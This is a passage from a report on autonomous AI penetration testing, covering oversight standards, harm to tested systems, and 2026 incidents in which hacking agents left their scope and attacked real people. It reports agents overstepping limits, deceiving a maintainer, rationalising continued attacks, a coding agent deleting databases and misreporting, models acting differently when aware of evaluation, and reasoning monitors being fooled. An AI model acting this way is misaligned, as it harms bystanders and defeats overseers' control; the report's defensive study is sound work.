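The main difference between the OWASP standard and a human tester's contract is that the standard places the limits outside the model. OWASP's *Safety Controls*, a non-binding guide to that domain, explains how. The people who run the agent keep a list of permitted actions in a file under the same change control as their code. When the model proposes an action, a separate program checks the action and its settings against the list, and runs it only if both match. Describing the list in the model's instructions doesn't count as enforcement. The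 list also achieves little if it includes a tool that can run any command.

A separate device limits which network addresses the agent can reach, and the agent has no password that would let it change those limits. OWASP warns against treating an agent's refusal to leave the boundary as evidence that the boundary works. A refusal doesn't test the boundary, and the agent may not refuse the next time.

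The guide also puts numbers on pace and stopping, as suggested starting points:

- The agent sends a server at most 100 requests per second for low-impact actions, and 10 for the most dangerous.
- After an emergency stop, new actions cease within 5 seconds and all connections end within 60.
- A program checks the target's health every 30 seconds if the system is critical and every 60 seconds if it is an ordinary live one. A failed check, or a reply that takes more than twice as long as normal, goes to a person.

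At 100 requests per second, an agent sends 6,000 requests in the minute between two checks. The hospital should start at a far lower rate for a small website.

### Whether to believe the report

An agent can respect every limit and still produce a misleading report. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Pentest Assurance Standard (APAS)* (2026), released on 4 November, deals mainly with that problem. It describes the OWASP standard as governing whether a platform can be trusted to operate, and itself as governing whether the platform's results can be relied on.

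For its higher grades, APAS requires coverage to be measured against a baseline that doesn't come from the agent, so an agent can't improve its figure by discovering less. Suppose the booking website has 50 functions, and the agent discovers 30 and tests 27. It has tested 90% of the functions it discovered but only 54% of the full list. An inventory from the owner counts as the weakest kind of independent baseline, since owners can also miss functions.

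A flaw counts as confirmed only when somebody reproduces it from recorded steps without relying on the agent's account. Flaws that nobody can safely trigger twice can be confirmed without reproduction, under strict conditions on evidence. Agreement between the agent's own components is not independent confirmation, so the checking module in ARTEMIS and Cloudflare's second agent are useful filters, but neither would be enough on its own to confirm a flaw.

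An agent's findings vary between runs, so when a claim rests on several runs, vendors must set the number in advance and may not report only the best one. An agent's failure to find a flaw again after a repair doesn't show that the repair worked, so someone has to repeat the recorded steps. Evaluators must also compare the agent's behaviour in runs labelled as an evaluation with its behaviour in blind runs, because an agent that is careful only when it knows it is being watched would get a better grade than it deserves.

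Nobody can obtain such a grade yet, because the alliance can't allow certificates until it publishes three companion documents, including the guide for evaluators. APAS certification also won't mean that an agent is safe to run. For now, the hospital can use the standard to ask vendors difficult questions, starting with who wrote the list of things to test.

### Young, self-assessed and written by sellers

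*Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* objects that employees of Astra Security, which sells an autonomous testing platform, wrote almost all of the OWASP standard. It suggests that the top tier might protect established sellers from smaller rivals. That tier has only three firm obligations, so the barrier looks low, but the conflict of interest is real. OWASP classes the standard as an incubator project, its category for early work, and now lists 14 contributors. One of them, Hinotoi-agent, supplied a machine-readable template for rules of engagement, drafted with AI assistance and reviewed by a person (*add machine-readable Rules of Engagement template appendix*, 2026).

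The Cloud Security Alliance has the same difficulty. All four people it names as lead authors and contributors work for Terra Security, which sells AI-driven penetration testing. Their text forbids presenting a standard that a market participant wrote or controls as a neutral industry standard. The alliance doesn't sell tests itself, but its publication comes uncomfortably close to what that clause forbids.

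The OWASP standard lets sellers assess themselves and has no certifying body or compulsory audit. APAS is stricter and requires an evaluator independent of the vendor for any agent-led test, but that requirement has little effect until certification opens.

The anonymous critic is less reliable on content. The critic claims that the OWASP standard ignores where customers' data goes when a third party hosts the model that processes it. The list of requirements dated a week later includes one on data residency, though only as a Tier 2 recommendation, so it would be more accurate to object that the standard gives the issue too low a priority. The critic also sees a contradiction between a scope that nobody can alter and an agent that discovers new targets. Below L4 this is easily resolved, because the agent can discover targets but a person decides whether to add them to the scope. At L4 the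 contradiction remains, because the agent adjusts the scope itself.

The critic is right about reproducibility. OWASP makes independent reproduction of findings a Tier 3 recommendation, which seems late because an owner needs it before paying for a repair. The guide is also new, and some of its details still conflict. It suggests keeping a running score of the risk the agent's actions have created, with each action counting for less over time. In one example an action counts for half after five minutes, but the formula recommended a few lines later takes about seven hours to reach half.

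The emergency stop and the external list of permitted actions may still be good ideas. Sellers know how these products fail, and Astra seems to have little to gain from inventing an unnecessary stop button. The greater danger is that a buyer will treat a seller's self-assessment as an independent inspection.

### The hospital under Tier 1

Suppose a vendor claims Tier 1 and proposes to test the live booking website at night. The hospital would name the website as the target. Tier 1 requires a list of systems that the agent can never touch, and the hospital would put the pumps, monitors, imaging machines and the connection to the records supplier on it. Tier 1 also has rules on internal addresses, which matter here because organisations reuse the same ranges, so the address of the hospital's print server could belong to a very different system on the supplier's side of the connection. Another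 rule covers time zones. Without it, an agent on a server abroad might start its night test during morning surgery.

During the test, software checks each action against the scope before the agent takes it. A person can watch and intervene, and must approve anything irreversible before the agent does it. If nobody answers a request for approval, the agent falls back on the safe option. When the agent can't tell whether a system is in scope, as with the payment page, it has to ask. Text on a web page that claims to authorise more testing must not widen the scope. Tier 1 also covers what happens when the agent comes across patients' data or a nurse's password. Afterwards, the vendor checks that the website is as it was before the test, and discloses its rate of false positives and what it did not test.

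That is much more than many human testers promise, but several protections the hospital needs most are in Tier 2. These include safeguards for live databases, ways to track and reverse changes, rules for particular industries such as health care, a sealed environment for the agent to run in, and limits on moving between parts of a network.

The Tier 1 rules on autonomy largely describe an L1 agent, which performs one technique at a person's request. The requirements for linking steps together begin in Tier 2. An agent that works through the night by itself therefore goes beyond what a Tier 1 claim covers. An agent that stays within the claim can't follow one weakness to the next, and that ability is much of the reason for using an agent.

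The hospital could add the five missing protections to the 72 requirements it already has without demanding all of Tier 2, because OWASP numbers every requirement so that contracts can cite them individually. Writing them into the contract would bind the vendor to meet them, which a self-assessment does not do. The hospital could also add the rule on linking steps if it wants the agent to attempt whole attacks.

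Then the hospital should check what it can for itself, on a replica. A staff member presses the emergency stop during an attack and times how long the traffic continues. The hospital also connects a spare computer, puts it on the forbidden list and gives it an inviting name. If the agent sends that computer anything, the live test should not go ahead.

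## What damage can an agent do to the systems it tests?

Suppose the hospital's checks go well. The agent stops when a staff member presses the button, leaves the forbidden computer alone, and spends the night attacking only the booking website. It can still harm the website's availability, integrity or confidentiality, the three properties that CISA uses to define an attack.

### Outages, altered records and exposed data

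A test harms availability when it overloads a system, crashes it or locks people out. Testers usually begin by scanning for machines that answer, and Lin and colleagues warn that a large scan can slow critical services much as a deliberate overload would. *Cochise* (2026), a paper on a testing agent, adds that an exploit can crash its target and that password guessing can lock accounts. Patients might find a hospital's website down, or a clerk might be unable to log in. People notice this kind of harm quickly, and restarting the system or resetting the account usually ends it.

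Harm to integrity is easier to miss. Some attacks on a website send commands to the database behind it, and Lin and colleagues note that these can change records or delete whole tables. An agent can also do damage just by using the site. If it makes 300 test bookings on a clinic's site and cancels only 290, ten appointments stay booked for patients who don't exist, and the clinic finds out when nobody turns up.

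An agent may also leave behind an administrator account that it created to prove it could. ARTEMIS summarises its progress and clears its working memory between sessions, so it could lose track of any account the summary left out. The hospital should therefore have a separate program record every change and use that record for the clean-up.

An agent can breach confidentiality by opening personal data, which is often the most direct proof of a flaw. It might open a full patient list when one record would be enough. Unlike a deleted table, which can be restored from a backup, a record that someone has copied can't be made private again.

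### Equipment that fails when someone scans it

Even a simple network scan, far milder than an attack, can disrupt some *operational technology*, the computing that controls physical equipment such as pumps, valves and robots. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) describes two accidents that began with a *ping sweep*, which sends a short message to every address on a network to see which ones answer. During one sweep, a nine-foot robotic arm that had been on standby started up and swung through about 180 degrees. During another, meant only to produce an inventory, a control system in a chip factory froze and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers.

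In a third accident, human consultants were running a penetration test on a gas utility's office network when they carelessly moved into a part connected directly to the pipeline control system. That system locked up, and the utility could not send gas for four hours.

All three accounts come from a 2005 report by Sandia National Laboratories, so the equipment was already old then. But machines of this kind stay in service for decades. In 2006, operators at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in the US had to shut down a reactor after controllers stopped responding and two water pumps failed. Nobody was testing the network, but engineers later found that the controllers crashed when they received too much traffic, which a fast scan would also produce.

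Hospital equipment has similar weaknesses. *Cybersecurity vulnerability analysis of medical devices purchased by national health services* reports that 20% of the flaws in medical devices were critical, about twice the usual share. It cites an infusion pump whose designers guarded well against memory faults but assumed that every network message was trustworthy. An agent tests that assumption when it sends such a pump thousands of malformed messages.

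There seems to be no published case of a network scan disrupting a medical device. The closest case is in a 2016 entry in the US Food and Drug Administration's database of device problems. During a heart procedure, a monitoring screen went black because antivirus software was scanning the computer running it. Staff waited about five minutes for a restart while the patient was sedated.

Repairs can also do damage. Stouffer and colleagues describe a security patch at NASA that made the computer controlling a large oven restart. The oven malfunctioned, and the resulting fire destroyed spacecraft hardware. The restart also disabled the alarm, so the fire burned for three and a half hours before anyone discovered it.

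### Agents with access to live data

The best-known accidents with AI agents on live systems involve coding agents, which write and run software for their users and are not meant to attack anything. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during a *code freeze*, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). Its user, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneur community SaaStr, had told the agent not to change any code without permission (The Register, 2025, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*).

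Replit recovered the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. But Lemkin also complained that the agent had made up data and included half-truths in an apology it wrote on request, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. After a self-test, the hospital should compare the website's database with a backup to find out what changed, because the agent's account may be wrong.

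In 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database and the backups stored with it in a single request that took nine seconds. Jer Crane, the company's founder, said the agent had been doing routine work in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by itself (ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* quotes his post). The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems*.

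A test environment offers little protection if an agent inside it can reach the live system. The hospital's replica should contain no working password for the real website, and the hospital should keep its backups where none of the agent's accounts can delete them.

Larger companies have had such accidents too. Futurism attributes at least two outages at Amazon Web Services in 2025 to faulty changes by Amazon's in-house coding tool.

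These cases are imperfect evidence about offensive agents, because a coding agent has permission to change the system from the start, while an offensive agent has to break in first. Once an offensive agent has administrator access, though, it could make the same mistake.

### Why there are no public accidents from AI penetration tests

There seems to be no public report of an autonomous penetration test causing an outage in 2025 or 2026. Such accidents could be rare, since owners have mostly used agents on source code and replicas, and people watched the tests on live systems that researchers have published. In the university trial, the five agent runs that produced findings did no reported harm. That is weak evidence, because an agent that caused an accident in 45% of its runs would still have a 5% chance of completing five runs without one.

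Firms may also be keeping quiet about the damage their tests cause. Contracts usually make the results of a penetration test confidential. A testing firm loses business if it publicises an outage it caused, and its client would be telling criminals which of its systems break easily. Neither may have to disclose an hour-long outage that loses no data. The Replit and PocketOS accidents became public because the customers, who had a grievance and no reason to hide it, wrote about them online.

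In some tests, even the owner's staff don't know that a test is under way. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (European Commission, 2025) sets rules for simulated attacks on the live systems of large financial firms, and requires secrecy so that defenders behave as they normally would. Staff who see a server crash during such a test may well record it as an ordinary fault.

Accidents caused by human testers are hardly better documented. When NIST updated its industrial guidance in 2023, its examples of scans and penetration tests gone wrong were still the ones from 2005. Human testers very likely caused other accidents in those 18 years, so we can infer little from the lack of reports about AI.

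Practitioners are worried about damage. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, 159 of whom had used language models for it in the past year. Of those 159, 27% named straying beyond the scope or safety limits as one of their two most frequent problems. The figure was 43% among those who mostly gave the model a goal and let it plan and carry out the steps. The category includes both attacks on the wrong system and unsafe actions on the right one, so these percentages don't measure how often agents cause damage. But one respondent had slowed down full automation because they considered it too dangerous, especially in long tasks where business continuity matters.

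### A benchmark that counts the damage

Most tests of offensive agents record only what the agent achieved. *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a 2026 Stanford course project by Ho, also recorded what the agent broke. Ho built two isolated targets. One was a business website with a login page and a database of invented personal details. The other simulated the control system of a water-treatment plant, including its pumps, tank levels and chemical levels.

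Four small models each had 30 minutes on each target. They all received the same objective and rules of engagement, which named the one machine in scope. They also had to prove each finding. Ho scored their reports against a list of known flaws, 11 in the website and 10 in the plant. A program checked every 20 seconds whether the target still worked for an ordinary user and, at the plant, whether the chemicals were at safe levels. Ho also counted how often an agent exposed a personal record, viewed a page with passwords or other credentials, or put the plant in an unsafe state.

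| Model | Website flaws found (of 11) | Website checks passed | Personal records exposed | Plant flaws found (of 10) | Plant checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 8 | 100% | 21,619 | 2 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku | 7 | 65% | 4,659 | 8 | 17% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The two models that did no harm also found almost nothing. Claude Haiku found the most flaws, but the plant failed more than four in five checks during Haiku's run. Ho recorded only one unsafe change in that run, so a single action may have caused most of the failures.

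GPT-5.1 Codex Mini never took the website down, so an owner who monitored only uptime would not have noticed that it exposed personal records 21,619 times, counting repeat requests for the same record. Many penetration tests would benefit from a limit on the number of records opened as well as on the number of requests sent.

Ho's risk score is harder to use. It equals 1/(1 + L), where L is a weighted total of harmful events, so a run with none should score 1. The harmless runs scored 0.69, which implies an L of 0.45 that Ho doesn't explain. Claude Haiku's run on the water plant scored 0.61, an L of 0.65, so one unsafe change added only 0.2. The two bad website runs had an L of roughly 1,250 and 5,000, or around 0.2 for each record exposed. The score therefore gives an unsafe change at a water plant about the same weight as one exposed customer record. Ho chose the weights by hand and recommends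 calibrating them. A hospital would need to give far more weight to a changed pump setting than to a single exposed record.

Each model had only one run per target, so chance could account for some of the differences, and Ho warns against reading the results as a ranking. Frontier models are much more capable than these four. They could be more careful or do more damage, and the pilot doesn't show which.

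The method is still worth copying. The hospital can run its agent on a replica filled with invented patient records, check every 20 seconds that the booking form works, and count how many of the records appear in the session logs. If the agent opens 4,000 of them to prove one flaw, it would probably do much the same with real records, and the hospital will have learned this without exposing any patient's data.

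### What speed changes

Sellers present speed as a benefit, and the Cloud Security Alliance post on AI penetration testing promises tests of thousands of systems in parallel, in hours instead of days. Doing the same work in less time also puts more load on the systems and leaves people less time to react. A nine-second deletion could begin and end between two of the health checks that the OWASP guide suggests. These checks can shorten an outage, but only blocking an irreversible action, or requiring a person to approve it first, can prevent it.

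Limits that work for one tester can also fail for several sub-agents. Suppose the hospital's login system locks an account after five wrong passwords in an hour, and each sub-agent may try one password per account per hour. If eight sub-agents try the same accounts without a shared count, they will lock every account, even though each sub-agent kept to its limit. Similarly, if several websites share a database, a cap on requests to each website can still let the combined requests overload the database. The limits need to cover the combined activity of all sub-agents, including the total load on any system the targets share.

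Running sub-agents in parallel also makes accidents harder to trace. ARTEMIS ran an average of about three sub-agents at a time. If a server stops while three of them are attacking it, the owner has to work out which one caused it before anyone can safely resume. On a live system, it seems sensible to run one line of attack at a time, even though the test takes longer.

An agent's speed makes testing safer in some ways, too. A short test can run during a quiet hour, and a program can pause an agent faster than a contact can reach a human tester by phone. An agent's logs are also more complete than most human testers' notes.

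### Replica or live system?

Testing on a properly isolated replica avoids most of the harm described above, because nobody depends on the replica and staff can restore it from a saved version. Staff can also test repairs on it, which might have prevented the NASA oven accident. After a 1999 petrol pipeline failure killed three people in Bellingham, Washington, investigators recommended that changes to pipeline control systems be tested on an offline system first.

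A replica lacks the real system's accumulated oddities and usually holds smaller, tidier data. A search that finishes at once on 500 invented patients might stall a database holding ten years of bookings. A replica also has no receptionists or security analysts, so testing on it can't show whether they would notice an attack.

The European Commission requires live tests largely for that last reason. Conventional penetration tests often examine one system in isolation, whereas a real attack involves an organisation's people and processes as well as its technology. But the Commission also lists crashes, damage to critical systems and lost or disclosed data as inherent risks of live tests, and limits them to firms for which they are justified. A regulator follows each stage, and the active phase should last at least 12 weeks. The hospital has no such regulator and would probably want a much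 shorter test.

An organization that takes bookings online can get much of the value of a live test by running the agent against a replica of its website. To make the replica realistic, staff can compare its settings with the real site's line by line and fill it with as many invented bookings as the real site holds. When the agent confirms a flaw on the replica, a person can often check whether the real site has it by looking up a version number or a setting. A human tester can then find out whether anyone would notice an intruder on the real site by taking a few harmless but suspicious actions, agreed in advance.

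If the hospital still wants a live test after that, the booking website is a reasonable candidate. The hospital can take a backup just before the test and close the booking form for the hour, so that restoring the site would not erase any new bookings. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, advises organisations adopting AI agents to begin with lower-risk uses and make sure people can reverse an agent's actions where necessary.

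An agent that tests medical or industrial equipment can cause harm that no backup can reverse, such as an overdose or a burst pipe. *ICSSPulse* (2026), which describes a testing tool for industrial systems, notes that aggressive tests of live plants are difficult because availability and safety take priority. The agent should therefore test only a replica or spare unit of such equipment, even if the copy is imperfect.

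Shared systems need a replica for a different reason. The people an outage would harm never agreed to the test. An overload on the booking website would lose an hour of appointments, but the same overload on the records supplier's servers could leave doctors at all 41 hospitals without their patients' allergy and prescription records.

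## Do agents stay within the scope they are given?

The doctors at those 41 hospitals would be no better off if the agent had been told to test only the booking website and had attacked the records supplier on its own. In 2026, several offensive agents strayed in roughly this way during tests of how well AI models can hack. The tests used practice networks and mostly invented targets, but in a small share of attempts the agents went after real people and companies that had nothing to do with the exercise.

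OpenAI's case was the first to become public. Anthropic describes it as several models breaking out of an isolated test environment and reaching the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two other institutions then published detailed accounts of their own cases, and both have since followed them up.

### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two cyber ranges by having seven models attack them in 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and let the agents use the internet because it wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do with the models.

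In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to deceive the maintainer of a public open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only somebody's vigilance had prevented it. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic also judged the model's behaviour severe.

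Mythos 5 strayed outside its scope in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models strayed in none of their 44 runs.

The agents' instructions named the networks to attack and listed several systems as out of scope, but didn't say what the agents could do on the internet (OpenAI, 2026). A human tester would have assumed that everything outside those networks was off limits, and AISI had assumed that a model with safety training would too.

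Nobody was watching the runs live. The agents began straying outside their scope on 25 July, and on the morning of 28 July AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its machines. Staff ended every run within an hour. AISI then searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing could resume around the start of October, after it tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests.

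### Six runs out of 141,006, then a seventh

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It found six in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. In four of the six, the model attacked the same company, so three organisations were affected.

The exercises came from Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for their developers. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two firms. In one exercise, the invented target happened to have the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked that company in four runs and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another exercise, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry, and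 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before the registry removed it. The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

None of the victims raised the alarm. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything, and neither had Anthropic or Irregular, although the earliest of these runs was in April.

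In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. The first search had missed a set of transcripts, so Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, going far beyond its hacking tests. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Anthropic found no other case as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs in total. Anthropic also paused some kinds of training while it added live monitoring, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

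Other developers have also reported cases, but counting each one separately would overstate the number of failures. OpenAI's models attacked a real website in an Irregular exercise with the same kind of name clash. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the later disclosures about its tests all stem from one underlying issue. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, found no evidence in an initial scan of its own evaluations that an agent had hacked an outsider.

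### Why 8% and 1 in 23,500 can't be compared

AISI's rate is 8% (10 of 122 runs), and Anthropic's, using its original count, is about 1 in 23,500 (6 of 141,006). AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's, but most of that difference probably comes from what each institution counted.

All of AISI's runs had an open internet connection and a difficult exercise. Anthropic's total covers many kinds of runs in which a model might have got online. If only 100 of those combined an open connection with a target that the model couldn't reach in the intended way, the rate among them would be 6%, close to AISI's.

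AISI also counted milder behaviour among its 19 actions, such as registering accounts with outside services, whereas Anthropic counted only unauthorised access to real systems. The most serious attempts AISI counted failed, so its figure would be much lower than ten under Anthropic's definition.

The runs in AISI's exercise were also not independent. One agent left public messages and materials for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them, so the ten runs are partly one episode that spread. Anthropic's count has a similar problem, because one unlucky choice of name accounts for four of the six cases.

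Neither figure measures the risk of a self-test. AISI's 8% is an average that includes one model at 21%, another at 3% and five at zero. A hospital that ran Mythos 5 against its website under careful limits could face a much lower risk than either figure, and one that ran it carelessly could face a higher risk. Estimating the risk would require knowing how many self-tests have been carried out and in how many the agent strayed, but nobody seems to have published those numbers.

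### Was it the set-up or the model?

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of *alignment*, meaning whether a model reliably acts as its makers and users intend. The models had been told that everything around them was simulated, so they treated real systems as simulated too. If that were the whole explanation, a hospital could avoid the problem by telling its agent that the systems are real.

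By September Anthropic had changed its mind, largely because of experiments in which it restarted the models partway through the original runs with altered evidence. Given clearer evidence that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might do harm but went on attacking much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same results one at a time, without the task history, and they were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

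The other two models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but treated it as in scope, and it attacked much less often once Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model was initially credited with stopping, but it carried on in most of the repeat runs.

AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar view of Mythos 5. The researchers restarted the model's worst run from just before the harmful step, using simulated tools so that nothing could reach a real person. They added up to 16 statements to the model's summary of its earlier work, saying that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of the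 25.

Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the prohibition in this experiment was in the model's notes, where it carries less authority than an instruction from the operator. But an agent on a long self-test also depends on notes, so a rule that the hospital states once at the start may later appear only there.

They also asked the models directly whether continuing would harm a real person. Six of the seven models in that comparison, including Mythos 5, often said yes in situations where they continued anyway when they resumed the task. The hospital would therefore learn little by asking its agent about the scope beforehand, since an agent can answer correctly and still act differently ten hours into a hard job.

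### How often other models stray

To see whether Mythos 5 was an isolated case, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise named an in-scope target and began with an account of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and what reason it gave when it didn't.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for holding back |
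|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

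GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be too difficult (last column). A more capable model that reasoned the same way might attempt it, which is one possible reason the rate rises from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic's newer models look much better than Mythos 5. Their training may have improved, but they also suspected more often that the exercise was a test of their behaviour, which may have made them more careful than they would be on a hospital's network. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might be more careful with real results than it was here, because in 89% of its runs it stated, correctly, that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

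Anthropic ran its own simulation, in which the only solution lay outside the scope, and got very different results for the same models. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The other laboratory's estimate for those two newer models was 1% or less. The design of the exercise seems to matter at least as much as the choice of model, so a vendor that quotes one such percentage to the hospital should have to describe the exercise behind it.

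### From hacking exercises to self-tests

Agents could stray when organisations test their own systems. An organisation in Project Glasswing can use Mythos 5, the model that strayed in AISI's exercise, likewise without cyber safeguards. It would also give the agent a hard goal and plenty of time. A live system usually has links that an agent could follow out of scope, such as the booking website's links to the records supplier and the payment company.

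The exercises also differed from a self-test in ways that should make a self-test safer. Some of AISI's tasks were, or seemed, nearly impossible. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without leaving the intended scope. AISI thinks hopeless tasks push models towards more "creative" solutions, although some agents left the scope even when they had everything they needed.

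This difference is smaller than it looks, because a self-test can also be impossible. If the hospital tells an agent to get into the patient database through the booking website, and the website is secure, the agent cannot succeed within its scope. Better security therefore brings the hospital's test closer to the conditions in which agents strayed. The hospital can avoid this by setting a goal that the agent can always reach, such as checking each of the website's 50 functions and reporting the results, with "nothing found" as an acceptable answer. If the hospital tests a replica, the flaws it plants to help measure what the agent misses would also guarantee that there is something to find.

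The missing instructions are easier to fix, since the hospital can write down what the agent may not do. Opus 4.7's response to clues about authorisation suggests that this would help a lot with some models, but the 3 runs in 25 suggest that it wouldn't be enough with Mythos 5.

The third difference is that an agent attacking a replica full of invented patients has more reason to think it is in a game than one attacking a real hospital with the hospital's permission. If the replica's network has a gap, the agent may reach the supplier's real server and mistake it for part of the simulation, as Mythos 5 mistook real systems for props. The name clash could happen too, because many hospitals are called St Mary's and an agent that can't reach one might find another. The hospital should therefore give its agent exact addresses instead of names, and tell it which parts of the set-up are copies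 and that anything else is real.

Text on a tested system can also mislead an agent about what it may attack, whether or not somebody wrote it for that purpose.

The best evidence that agents stay in scope comes from the university trial of ARTEMIS, in which the researchers saw no agent break the rules. That trial resembles a self-test far more closely than any of the 2026 cases, and its network had enough flaws to keep an agent busy without leaving it. But if each of the trial's five productive agent runs had AISI's 8% chance of straying, all five would still stay in scope about 65% of the time, or about 31% of the time at Mythos 5's 21%. The 2025 models may also have stayed in scope partly because they weren't capable of attacking an outsider.

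Irregular offers a different defence, that the incidents came mostly from errors in setting up the tests. It attributes most of the issues to controls on internet access and says the real website was so poorly protected that most frontier models could break into it. It also says that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most such incidents, though this may change as models get stronger. Irregular built the faulty exercise, so it has an interest in this explanation. Anthropic, despite its revised view of the models, agrees that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended.

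The set-up view is probably right about Anthropic's cases. It fits AISI's less well, because AISI opened the connection on purpose and its mistake was to keep relying on a judgement it had made about earlier, weaker models. Even where the view is right, it should reassure only owners who expect to make no set-up errors. Irregular tests models for leading AI developers, yet an open connection in its exercises went unnoticed from January to July. A hospital's IT team doing this for the first time could easily make a similar mistake. It needs both reliable limits and an agent that behaves well if they fail, because the evidence so far doesn't justify relying on either one alone.

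### Instructions, network limits and live monitoring

The institutions have drawn fairly similar practical conclusions. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network in each set of instructions. It also wants limits phrased as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An agent that discovers a claim is false has to guess what else is untrue, but an order still applies if the connection turns out to be open.

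Anthropic asks testers to check beforehand that the agent can complete the task. Irregular wants to recheck invented names before every run, because somebody may have registered a matching website since the last one. Anthropic is preparing separate guidance for Mythos 5 customers that will be more relevant to defenders testing their own systems.

None of the institutions would rely on instructions alone. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November, warns against depending solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises organisations to limit an agent's permissions, give it only short-lived credentials and practise the emergency shutdown. The guidance covers test environments but not production systems where agents operate, so it would help the hospital more with a replica than with the live website. AISI (2026) likewise holds that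 a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Anthropic's default is now a sealed environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and testers should verify this before each evaluation. AISI staff now have to justify internet access each time. The hospital can apply both rules when testing on a replica. On the live website, it can let the agent's machine reach only the website's own addresses. That limit wouldn't stop an agent that controls the website's server from using the server's own connection to the records supplier, so the hospital would also have to block or closely restrict that connection during the test.

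Live monitoring is the hardest of the three to do well. Irregular explains that its logs are full of attacks because the models are there to attack, and that ordinary monitoring tools flag most of the legitimate ones. The agents strayed in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of simulations would therefore raise at least 100 false alarms for every real case. The hospital has only one test to watch, so it can have a person check each alarm.

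What the monitor checks also matters. When Anthropic replayed its incidents, its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. Other monitors, which read the models' reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because they, like the model, accepted its argument that everything was simulated. An alarm that ignores the agent's reasoning can't be misled this way. The hospital could have a program end the test whenever the agent's machine, or the server under attack, contacts an address that isn't on the list. AISI's alert on 28 July came from its outgoing traffic, and a rule like this could have stopped the run three days earlier.

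## Who has to authorise the test, and who answers for it if it goes wrong?

When an alarm ends a test because the agent contacted an address off the list, the owner of that address never agreed to the test. The hospital can authorise testing only on systems it has the right to open up. It can be hard to tell where that right ends, and two penetration testers once went to jail because officials disagreed about it.

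### A courthouse in Iowa

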